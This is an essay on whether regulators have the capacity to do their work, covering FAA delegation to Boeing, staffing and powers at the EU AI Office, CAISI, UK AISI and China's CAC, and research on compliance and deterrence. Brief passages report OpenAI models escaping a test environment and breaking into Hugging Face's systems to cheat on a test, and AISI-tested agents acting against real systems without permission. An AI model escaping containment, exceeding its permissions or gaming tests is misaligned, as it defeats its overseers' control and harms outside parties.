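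The main danger of delegation is that the regulator loses the skill to do the work itself. The international panel on the 737 MAX suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked the insight to assess Boeing's compliance because they had not been involved enough. An agency that delegates because it is short of skilled staff gives its remaining staff less practice, and then has a stronger reason to delegate the next project. Engineers who want to design and test things will also find working at the agency less attractive.

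Which tasks a regulator delegates to companies matters a great deal. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, so the FDA depends on them for evidence, but its staff reanalyse the data and make the decision. At Boeing, company employees often decided whether the evidence was good enough. The FDA's method requires much more skilled labour, but it gives the agency a chance to find errors and keeps its reviewers in practice.

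A regulator can also test its delegates. An airworthiness certificate is the final approval for a finished plane. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume for some planes, and the two issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July that its inspectors had seen comparable production quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, and it returned the task to Boeing in full.

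This was a good test because it compared the delegate's work with the regulator's own work on the same production line. The result is less reassuring about new designs, because judging unfamiliar software such as MCAS is less routine than checking a finished plane against an approved design. Another limitation is that Boeing knew throughout that the FAA was watching. *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, a German news report from 2026, describes the inspector general's new audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers.

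Delegation is therefore safest for familiar work that the regulator could still do itself. But regulators are most tempted to delegate when a technology is new and difficult, which is when they understand it least and are least able to notice mistakes. An agency that never had the skill isn't really delegating, because it had no judgement of its own to hand over.

### Signs that an agency lacks capacity

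Waiting for a disaster to find out whether a regulator is weak usually means finding out too late. Budgets and staff numbers are easy to find, but they are little help in judging a regulator unless someone has worked out how many people the job needs. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no adequate method for deciding how many staff it needed to oversee its delegates.

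The content of an agency's findings is more revealing. The same audit found that the FAA's oversight of delegates often turned up paperwork errors and other minor problems rather than faults that could disable a critical system. Inspectors who do not understand a product can still notice a missing signature, so an agency that reports many small violations may be unable to find serious ones.

An agency that regularly learns of serious problems from accidents, journalists or the company itself probably lacks information of its own. Outsiders can test this by giving the agency's staff a case with a known fault, or by asking them to reproduce a company's analysis without the company's help. The Basel Committee tested banks in a similar way in its exercise with identical loans, and a legislature could commission such a test of a regulator.

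Refusals are harder to interpret, because an agency that never rejects anything may be timid, or it may have such a strong reputation that companies don't submit weak applications. How the agency responds when a specialist objects is better evidence. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 56 percent said there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety. Staff can be wrong about their employer, but a figure that high among the people who do the work should prompt an inquiry.

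Staff often know about a shortage before anyone else. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, three unions warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent, and that audits after approval were unlikely to find unsafe features. Unions have an interest in more jobs, and legislators hear complaints about understaffing from nearly every agency, but this warning deserved more attention than most because the unions identified which checks would stop and what kind of fault would get through.

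## How much capacity the bodies that oversee AI have

The specialist bodies that oversee advanced AI in Europe, the United States and Britain were set up in 2023 or later, and it is still unclear how many people they need. By contrast, the unions that warned about the FAA in 2017 could say which checks an established agency was about to lose.

The four bodies that matter most for frontier models are the AI Office in Brussels, CAISI in Washington, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). AISI is a research organisation inside the science ministry. The CAC regulates the Chinese internet, and companies need its approval before they offer a chatbot to the public.

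| | AI Office (EU) | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) | CAC (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Very few, with no permanent director | About 250 in August 2025; now more than 100 technical staff | Spread over national and provincial offices; number working on AI unknown |
| Money | €46.5 million at the start | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | About eight times CAISSI's budget | Unknown for AI alone |
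| Legal powers | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict sales, fine up to 3 percent of turnover | None over developers | None over developers | Approve, inspect and suspend public services |
| Access to models | Can require it | By agreement | By agreement, often before release | Can require tests and details of training data |
| Independence | Part of the Commission, which also promotes AI | Staff informally report to the White House | Inside a ministry, close to the prime minister's office | Same organisation as a Communist Party office |

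Of the three Western bodies, only the AI Office has legal powers, and its safety unit is less than half the size of AISI's technical staff.

### The AI Office

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained powers over any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the office can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 percent is €600 million, about thirteen times the office's original budget. The office can also fine a company for refusing to answer a request for information, and it can interview a company's staff, according to McNeil (2026) in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. It sent its first formal requests for information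 on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Only some of the staff at the European Commission's AI Office can examine a model, because the office also employs economists, lawyers and people who promote European AI. Before the new powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that just over 40 of the office's roughly 140 staff worked in the AI safety unit. Most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models, which is probably the same unit counted differently. McNeil reports that the office is adding 38 people.

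The EU AI Office's hiring record suggests that new staff may take a while to arrive. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened the following month, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). More than a year later it had about 125. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives several reasons for the slow hiring. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Applications took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits had to be EU citizens, which excluded most of the world's specialists. The office was still looking for a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser.

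The law also has a gap that a larger staff would not close. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. The AI Act generally exempts companies' pre-release testing, so it was unclear whether the office could act, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

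The AI Office's independence is harder to judge. The European Commission has it promote AI innovation as well as enforce the rules, which resembles the conflict that damaged the Minerals Management Service, an agency that both collected royalties from oil companies and regulated their safety. The AI Office's conflict is milder because it collects no royalties from AI companies. The greater pressure will probably come from the Commission's leaders, who have yet to decide whether to tighten regulation, since doing so could put Europe at a disadvantage if other countries do not follow. Earlier fines on American technology companies have also angered President Trump, so a technical finding against a large American developer could easily become a matter of trade policy.

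### How many models 36 people can evaluate

A rough calculation shows what a unit of this size could do in a year:

- 36 people × 44 working weeks = 1,584 person-weeks
- half of that time spent on evaluations = 792 person-weeks
- 792 ÷ 40 person-weeks for each evaluation = about 20 evaluations

Only the 36 is a reported figure. The 44 weeks allow for holidays and sickness. The unit would spend the other half of its time reading companies' documents, handling incidents and preparing cases. Forty person-weeks, or five people working for eight weeks, is a guess at how much work a serious examination of one model takes.

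Twenty is close to the number of important releases in a year. Anthropic released new Claude models six times in 2025, and OpenAI released at least six models. If six other developers released two each, the total would be 24. The unit could therefore examine most new models once, but would have no time to retest them after an update or to investigate a company it suspected of hiding something. Twenty-seven companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models by September 2025, though most of them do not build frontier models.

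The result depends heavily on the figure of 40 weeks per evaluation. At 20 weeks each, the unit could do 40 evaluations, and at 80 weeks it could do ten. But AISI has warned that tests run on a small computing budget can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack. The most informative evaluations may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Forty quick evaluations could leave the public less safe than ten thorough ones if people took each pass as proof that a model was harmless.

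The office could, however, examine some models more closely than others. The same 792 person-weeks would cover five evaluations four times as thorough as those assumed here, which the office could reserve for the most capable models and for companies whose documents look doubtful. Thirty-six people are too few for routine inspection but may be enough for selective inspection, if they choose well and companies can't predict what they will choose.

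Some experts want many more staff. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission to raise the number of staff to 160 by 2030. On the same assumptions, 160 people could do 88 evaluations a year. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier argued that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 people between them. Neither number came with a public account of the work those people would do, so the numbers are better evidence that there is a shortage than of how many people are needed.

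### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI has closer access to the leading American developers than the AI Office does, but much less money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026. If an experienced engineer costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the full $10 million would pay for 40 engineers and leave nothing for computing.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously advanced a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal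 to remove the bill's cap on technical experts. Even the FAA lacked a good method for estimating its staffing needs, so it is not surprising that Congress lacks one for a centre this new. But Congress could commission an estimate like the one for Brussels.

CAISSI's independence has become a more urgent problem than its budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. The centre hired a director in April, but the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. CAISSI has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

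The two former officials spoke anonymously, but other reporting is consistent with their account. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

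Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps funding, from being closer to the president. This is plausible because a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it the same day. No one has produced evidence that officials altered a finding. But now that the centre no longer publishes its reports, outsiders would be unlikely to discover an alteration, and the centre's specialists cannot point to a public record when a superior overrules them. The centre could move closer to the White House and still publish its reports, which would keep most of the benefit and remove much of the danger.

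### Britain's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built up technical skill faster than the EU's AI Office. AISI had about 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and now reports more than 100 technical staff. It started with £100 million, over twice the AI Office's funding. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

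*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that in July 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real systems or people without permission on nineteen occasions across ten evaluation runs. AISI therefore does not have to rely on companies or journalists to learn of serious problems. The incidents also show that testing powerful agents carries risks, which a larger programme would have to control.

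AISI has no law to enforce, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Legal powers would protect its access to models if a company became unwilling to provide it. They might also make companies more guarded, since engineers speak less freely to someone who can fine their employer. Britain could reduce this problem by giving the powers to a separate regulator and leaving AISI to test models, though the regulator would still need enough skill to understand the results.

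AISI is also close to the government of the day. One of its 2026 job advertisements, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, mentions "direct lines to No. 10". In September its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). As with CAISSI, such links help a warning reach ministers quickly but give staff little protection if ministers don't want to hear it.

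### China's internet regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), unlike the Western bodies, can keep a product off the market until it is satisfied. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, companies whose public services could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can inspect a service and demand an explanation of its training data. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered, 238 of them that year.

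That is about twelve times the number of evaluations in the Brussels estimate, but the checks are different. Companies do much of the testing themselves. Under a 2024 technical standard, they must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The first risk on the standard's list is content that violates "core socialist values". A chatbot could pass such a test and still be able to help someone attack a computer network.

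The measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory can fall outside them, as it can in Europe. In 2025 Chinese standards bodies published a safety framework that also covers loss of control over AI, but it is not binding. The CAC is not independent, because it shares its organisation with the office of a Communist Party commission. This gives it power over companies but makes it unlikely to publish a finding that the party dislikes.

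### Middle powers and American states

Most governments have less capacity than these four. The *Mapping* study covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Most of the bodies it mapped had their mandates before general-purpose AI appeared. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas it examined (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. None of the nineteen jurisdictions outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers concerning model evaluation.

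Most evaluation bodies in the study cannot act on their results, but this is not necessarily a fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but cannot change the rules. Its recommendations have influence because it publishes them and another agency can impose them. A body that evaluates AI needs a similar partner agency. In most of the countries studied, however, the bodies with enforcement powers oversee the banks, hospitals or government departments that use AI. If such a regulator learns that a model is dangerous, it can tell a bank to stop using the model but cannot make the developer fix it.

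American states have passed AI laws much faster than they have built agencies to carry them out. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) count one state AI law in 2016 and 131 in 2024. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council, some of whom described making decisions with tightly limited knowledge, staff and time. The state now requires its agencies to track the AI systems they use and to notify people those systems may affect. But residents who never receive a notice cannot enforce the requirement to notify them, and the AI-specific procedures for challenging a decision are still only advisory. North Carolina has assigned each missing protection to an office and set a date for it, so some of these gaps may be temporary.

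These rules come from one state and mostly concern the government's own software, so they are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. But the federal government has had similar trouble. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that used public records to check whether 45 federal AI requirements had been implemented, and could verify fewer than 40 percent of them. Some agencies may have complied without leaving a record, but a legislature cannot tell them apart from agencies that did nothing.

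### AI as a tool for regulators

AI might help with these shortages. It can read thousands of pages of company documents, write test programs and run the same test many times, and an agency can use it for this work without having to match OpenAI's salaries. A small unit would gain most, because its specialists could concentrate on the results that look wrong.

The gain is limited because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose it makes 60 percent of the work in an evaluation (an invented figure) ten times faster. The remaining 40 percent, such as negotiating access, judging ambiguous results and preparing a case that will stand up in court, takes as long as before. An evaluation that took 40 person-weeks then takes 18.4, and the Brussels unit could do 43 a year instead of 20. Even if AI did its share instantly, the unit could do no more than 49. With better tools, the number of evaluations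 would depend more on the supply of lawyers and senior specialists and on the cost of computing, which is a serious problem for a centre with $10 million a year.

Using AI tools to double the number of evaluations would still be a large improvement for a regulator if the amount of testing needed stayed the same, but developers use the same tools more freely. According to Uuk's newsletter, Anthropic has reported handing a growing share of its development work to AI. If developers release models twice as often, or if each model can do twice as many things that need testing, the extra evaluations will only keep up with the extra testing needed.

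Governments also adopt new tools slowly. In October 2026, outside advisers urged the European Commission to appoint AI officers by mid-2027 and run trials in two or three volunteer departments by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes*. They said any gain in efficiency would depend on changing how the administration works. A developer releasing models at Anthropic's 2025 pace would have about seven releases before those trials were due. The evaluation units could move faster than the rest of the Commission, since their staff already know how to use AI.

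Regulators also depend on the companies they supervise for the best tools. Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, but a company can withdraw such an offer. A model may also miss faults in another model from the same developer if both learned from similar data. Regulators can reduce this risk by checking one company's model with a competitor's and by having people repeat a sample of the work by hand. That takes skilled staff, so AI can more easily expand the capacity of a body like AISI than create capacity in a government that has none.

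## Why companies obey regulators, and why they do not

A regulator with enough skilled staff can find out whether a company is breaking a rule, but the company still decides whether to follow it. Its willingness to comply can come from fear of a fine or from a belief that the rule is right.

Willingness to comply is different from ability, as drivers with faulty seat belt interlocks found. It is also different from compliance, which is behaviour that matches a rule whether or not the rule caused it. Almost everybody drives on the correct side of the road, but Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, point out that there is very little to gain by driving on the wrong one. A company can also comply with a rule that does not achieve its purpose. Northern Rock's supervisor approved its risk models three months before savers queued to withdraw their money. The interlock still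 raised belt use even though many drivers disobeyed it.

### When breaking a rule pays

The standard economic account, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, treats a violation as a gamble. Breaking a rule does not pay when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose a factory saves 100 by leaving its pollution filter off, and the fine is 300. Breaking the rule is unprofitable on average only if the chance of detection exceeds 100 ÷ 300, or one third. At a 25 percent chance, the factory expects to pay 75 in fines and come out 25 ahead. At 40 percent, it expects to pay 120 and lose 20. This assumes that the factory keeps the 100 when caught. If it has to hand that back too, the threshold falls to one quarter.

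Raising the fine is cheaper than hiring inspectors, but it has limits. If a company saves 100 by breaking a rule and inspectors detect one violation in a hundred, the fine must exceed 10,000 to deter it, and a company can't pay more than it owns. The law may also cap the fine. The Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen gives the maximum criminal fine as twice the gross gain or twice the gross loss, whichever is greater. If the violation costs other people no more than the 100 the company gains, the maximum is 200, which deters only when the chance of detection is above one half. If it does 1,000 worth of damage, the maximum is 2,000, and any chance above 5 percent is enough.

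The formula also treats a company as one person. A manager who cheats may collect a bonus this year, while the shareholders pay the fine long after the manager has left. A fine large enough to deter the shareholders may therefore have little effect on the manager who decides whether to comply.

The formula alone predicts more cheating than there seems to be. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, told the US Congress that there were about 100,000 federal and state workplace safety inspections a year. The United States has some eight million workplaces, so an average one could go 80 years without an inspection. Employers have other selfish reasons to prevent injuries, such as insurance premiums, but some probably also follow the rules because they think they should.

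### Obeying an authority that seems fair

The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since 1990 that people obey the law largely because they believe the authorities are entitled to obedience. He thinks they believe this when officials treat them fairly. He defines fairness by the procedure rather than the outcome, so officials are fair when they listen, apply the rules neutrally, show respect and seem to have good motives.

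If Tyler is right, fairness has a practical advantage over deterrence, because people who obey willingly also obey when nobody is watching. Tyler and Mentovich also argue that threats can drive out people's own reasons for obeying, so surveillance creates a need for more surveillance. They cite, among other studies, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's survey on the nuclear waste repository at Wolfenschiessen, but that survey tested an offer of money, so it is weak evidence about the effect of fines.

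Jackson (2015), in *On the dual motivational force of legitimate authority*, used survey answers from drivers whom the Scottish police had stopped to examine why fair treatment might matter. Drivers who felt fairly treated were more willing to obey traffic laws in future. A sense of duty to obey the police explained part of this link, but a belief that the police shared the drivers' sense of right and wrong explained more. If company engineers are like these drivers, it would help for a regulator to explain what a rule is for as well as insist on its authority.

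*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) is a broader test of whether fairness and legitimacy are linked to compliance. This meta-analysis pooled the results of 64 earlier studies with more than 112,000 participants. It reports correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Relationship | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
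|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and belief in legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Belief in legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other. Perceived fairness accounts for about 22 percent of the differences in people's belief in legitimacy, but only 1 percent of the differences in their compliance. Belief in legitimacy accounts for 2 percent of the differences in compliance. Its correlation with compliance is higher, at 0.23, in the studies that followed people over time, but there were only seven such samples, and a correction for missing studies lowers the figure to 0.19.

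Even these modest figures may overstate what a regulator could gain by treating people more fairly, because people who already respect the law may judge the police more kindly. Walters had earlier followed young men with long records of delinquency and found that their belief in legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but their views on fairness at 18 did not predict their belief in legitimacy a year later. Nagin and Telep reviewed newer studies in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* and still found no good evidence that fairer policing makes people see the police as more legitimate and so obey the law more.

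Programmes that train police to treat people fairly offer a more direct test. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) pooled evaluations of such programmes and found that they improved compliance and cooperation. The effect on belief in legitimacy was positive but not statistically significant. Fair treatment may therefore improve compliance, though perhaps for a different reason than Tyler gives.

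Hardly any of this evidence is about companies. Walters and Bolger's samples consist of students, prisoners, drivers, taxpayers and other individuals, and most of the questions are about the police. A compliance manager may well respond to a courteous inspector as a driver responds to a courteous police officer, but the manager often has to ask for money from directors who have never met the inspector and may care only about the cost. Officials owe companies fair treatment in any case, but nobody has shown how much it would increase compliance.

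### Persuasion first, punishment later

Regulators often can't tell companies that want to obey from companies that are weighing their chances of being punished. To deal with this, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that the regulator begin with advice and persuasion. If the company does not respond, the regulator sends a warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or withdraws the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator becomes lenient again.

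Ayres and Braithwaite draw the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom and penalties above it, because most cases should end at the bottom. Starting with punishment would antagonise companies that had made an honest mistake, and they might then do only what the letter of the law requires. Using persuasion alone would let cynical companies ignore the regulator. Escalation lets the regulator learn about a company from how it reacts. The threat of losing a licence also makes the early conversations more persuasive, even if the regulator rarely carries it out.

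The drawback of starting with a warning is that a company loses almost nothing the first time it is caught. Suppose a company saves 100 a year by cheating, and the regulator has a 50 percent chance of catching it each year. On average, the company will cheat for two years and gain 200 before the warning comes. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, it will cheat for ten years on average and gain 1,000. A government might accept that for untidy record-keeping, where most offenders stop once somebody speaks to them, but it could not accept it for a violation that might kill thousands of people. Baldwin and Black make the same objection and argue that where a risk is catastrophic, the regulator may have to go straight to its strongest sanctions.

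Escalation also depends on knowing who is breaking the rules. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat could respond to violations with anything from a warning letter to cutting off a factory's electricity. In one year, it cut off power or water to about a tenth of the plants in one sample. Yet many plants kept polluting above the legal limits because the regulator could not trust the audits meant to identify them.

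### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report by a private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

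The researchers worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a fifth of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been closer to the engineers' readings.

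The auditors' readings under the old system were largely fictitious. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors also reported that 73 percent of plants were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the job and did not require more honest auditors.

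The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, with the largest drops at the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The legal penalties had not changed, but the regulator had become more likely to learn of a violation.

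Duflo and colleagues changed several parts of the audit system at once, so they cannot separate the effects. They suspect that each part needs the others. Without repeat measurements, for example, a well-paid auditor could take both the fee and a bribe, and without random assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. The experiment lasted two years, which may have been too short for plants and auditors to find new ways to collude.

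### Income that someone else reports

Danish tax returns allow a similar comparison between people's own reports and reports from others. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) used a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited half of them and deliberately left the other half unaudited. Taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, had also reported, and on 37 percent of the income that only they reported.

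Third parties report 95 percent of Danish income. The evasion rate is 0.3 percent on that income and 37 percent on self-reported income, or about 2 percent overall. The gap between the two rates suggests that Danes comply mostly because they have little opportunity to cheat, though some may also be exceptionally honest. The comparison isn't perfect, because self-employed people earn much of the self-reported income and may differ from employees in other ways.

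The following year, the authority sent letters threatening some taxpayers with an audit. Those taxpayers reported more income, and the increase was larger when the letter gave a higher chance of an audit. People who had already been audited also reported more than before, presumably because they now thought another audit was more likely. Both results fit the deterrence formula, except that people act on the chance of detection they perceive. A regulator that is good at detecting violations therefore deters fewer of them if companies don't know how good it is.

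### Random inspections in California

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because agencies often inspect a workplace after an accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so an inspection can look effective even if it did nothing. Between 1996 and 2006, however, California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had been eligible but not selected. Their results, published in Science, were the basis of Levine's testimony.

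Inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury-claim costs than the comparison group. Evidence suggested that the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove firms out of business. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8 percent.

Fear of punishment explains at most part of this result. Levine notes that an inspector may also have told a firm about a hazard or made its managers pay more attention to safety. A firm that repairs a machine once told of the danger was already willing to comply but lacked information. Such firms give regulators a good reason to begin with advice, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The study cannot show how many there were, and it does not measure how much the possibility of an inspection improves safety at firms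 that are never inspected.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, on a fixed sequence of speeds. The software identified the test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls in full. It turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

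Volkswagen's diesel cars passed every official emissions test but defeated the purpose of the rule by polluting more on the road. The company knew how to control emissions and how to recognise a test, so neither technical advice nor more frequent laboratory tests would have helped. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reports. Volkswagen first denied having software that recognised tests, then admitted it in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

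The Justice Department announced that the company had agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and a further $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. With repairs and buybacks, estimates of the total cost reached about $21 billion. The penalties come to some $7,300 for each affected car in the United States. If cheating saved a hypothetical $1,000 a car, a 14 percent chance of detection should have been enough to deter it. Either the people responsible thought the chance was lower, or they were protecting their own careers at the company's expense. If they expected the official tests not to expose them, they were right for about seven years.

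When companies can tell that they are being tested, they have a reason to prepare for the test instead of meeting the standard. The repeat measurements in Gujarat were harder to prepare for because the engineers came unannounced. Similarly, since September 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory.

### What a regulator can change by design

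Regulators have the most influence over whether companies expect to be caught breaking the rules. They can take measurements themselves, collect reports from people who gain nothing by lying, choose and pay the auditors, and vary their tests. These methods deter cynical companies and reassure honest ones that competitors aren't undercutting them by cheating, and the regulator doesn't have to guess anyone's motives. Legislators usually have to set the maximum penalty, but an agency can decide how consistently to apply the penalties it has.

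A regulator can also explain its decisions, hear objections, and help companies that are willing to comply but don't know how. These steps take few resources, and the California results suggest that the help, at least, may prevent some harm. A regulator has much less influence over whether managers agree with a rule's purpose. A manager who thinks a safeguard is pointless may install it after a polite explanation and still look for a way round it.

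The main danger of relying on detection is that close supervision will replace goodwill with grudging obedience, as Tyler and Mentovich describe. That could matter a great deal where inspectors can see only part of what a company does. But closer checking reduced pollution in Gujarat, and the benefits of an inspection in California seem to have lasted for years. If supervision weakened goodwill in either place, the gain outweighed the loss.

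### From small firms to very large ones

The best experiments studied people and firms with little power. The plants in Gujarat each had less than about $2 million in capital, the Californian firms had an average of 34 employees, and the Danes were individual taxpayers. A regulator of nuclear reactors, large aircraft or advanced AI may oversee only a handful of companies, each with more money than the regulator.

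With so few companies, the regulator can inspect all of them rather than a random sample. A large company also keeps more records than a small one, and more of its employees are in a position to report wrongdoing, although Volkswagen's software stayed secret for years. Large companies do respond to penalties. Levine describes how the US safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. Very large manufacturing plants then reported injury rates more than twice as high, apparently because they had begun to record injuries they used to leave out.

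Averages are less useful when a regulator oversees only a few companies and any one of them could cause a disaster. A 9 percent fall in injuries across hundreds of firms is worth having even if some of them ignored the inspector completely. With five such companies, the regulator needs to know about the one least willing to comply, and can learn almost nothing about it from an average.

Independent auditing is also harder to arrange when the industry consists of a few giant companies. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the sample, so losing one client mattered little to a firm and the researchers had plenty of auditors to assign. With a few giant companies, only two or three audit firms may understand the technology, and all of them may hope for other work from the same clients. Paying these auditors from a central fund would remove only part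 of their reason to be lenient, so the regulator would need enough expertise to repeat some of the measurements itself.

The threat at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, closing the business, is also less believable when the company is large. Gujarat's regulator could cut off the power to a textile plant, but few governments would shut down a carmaker with hundreds of thousands of employees, and the carmaker knows it. A regulator of large companies therefore needs a sanction that is painful but that it would actually use. Refusing to approve a new product is one of the better options, because it costs the company future sales without closing the business. Volkswagen finally admitted to cheating on emissions tests because regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models.

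## Why states keep agreements on dangerous technologies, and why they break them

No authority stands above governments, so nobody can withhold approval from a state as regulators did from Volkswagen. International law generally binds a state only if it has consented, so a government can refuse to join an agreement. Most arms control treaties also let a member leave after giving notice. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

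Agreements can also run out. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to respect its central limits for another year, but President Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*.

Enforcement is therefore left to the other members, which works better in some areas than in others. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade with disarmament. Trade rules rest on an exchange of benefits, so a country can answer an illegal tariff with a tariff of its own. Retaliating in kind against a state that secretly makes biological weapons would mean making them too. Independent inspection matters so much in disarmament because a single violator endangers everyone.

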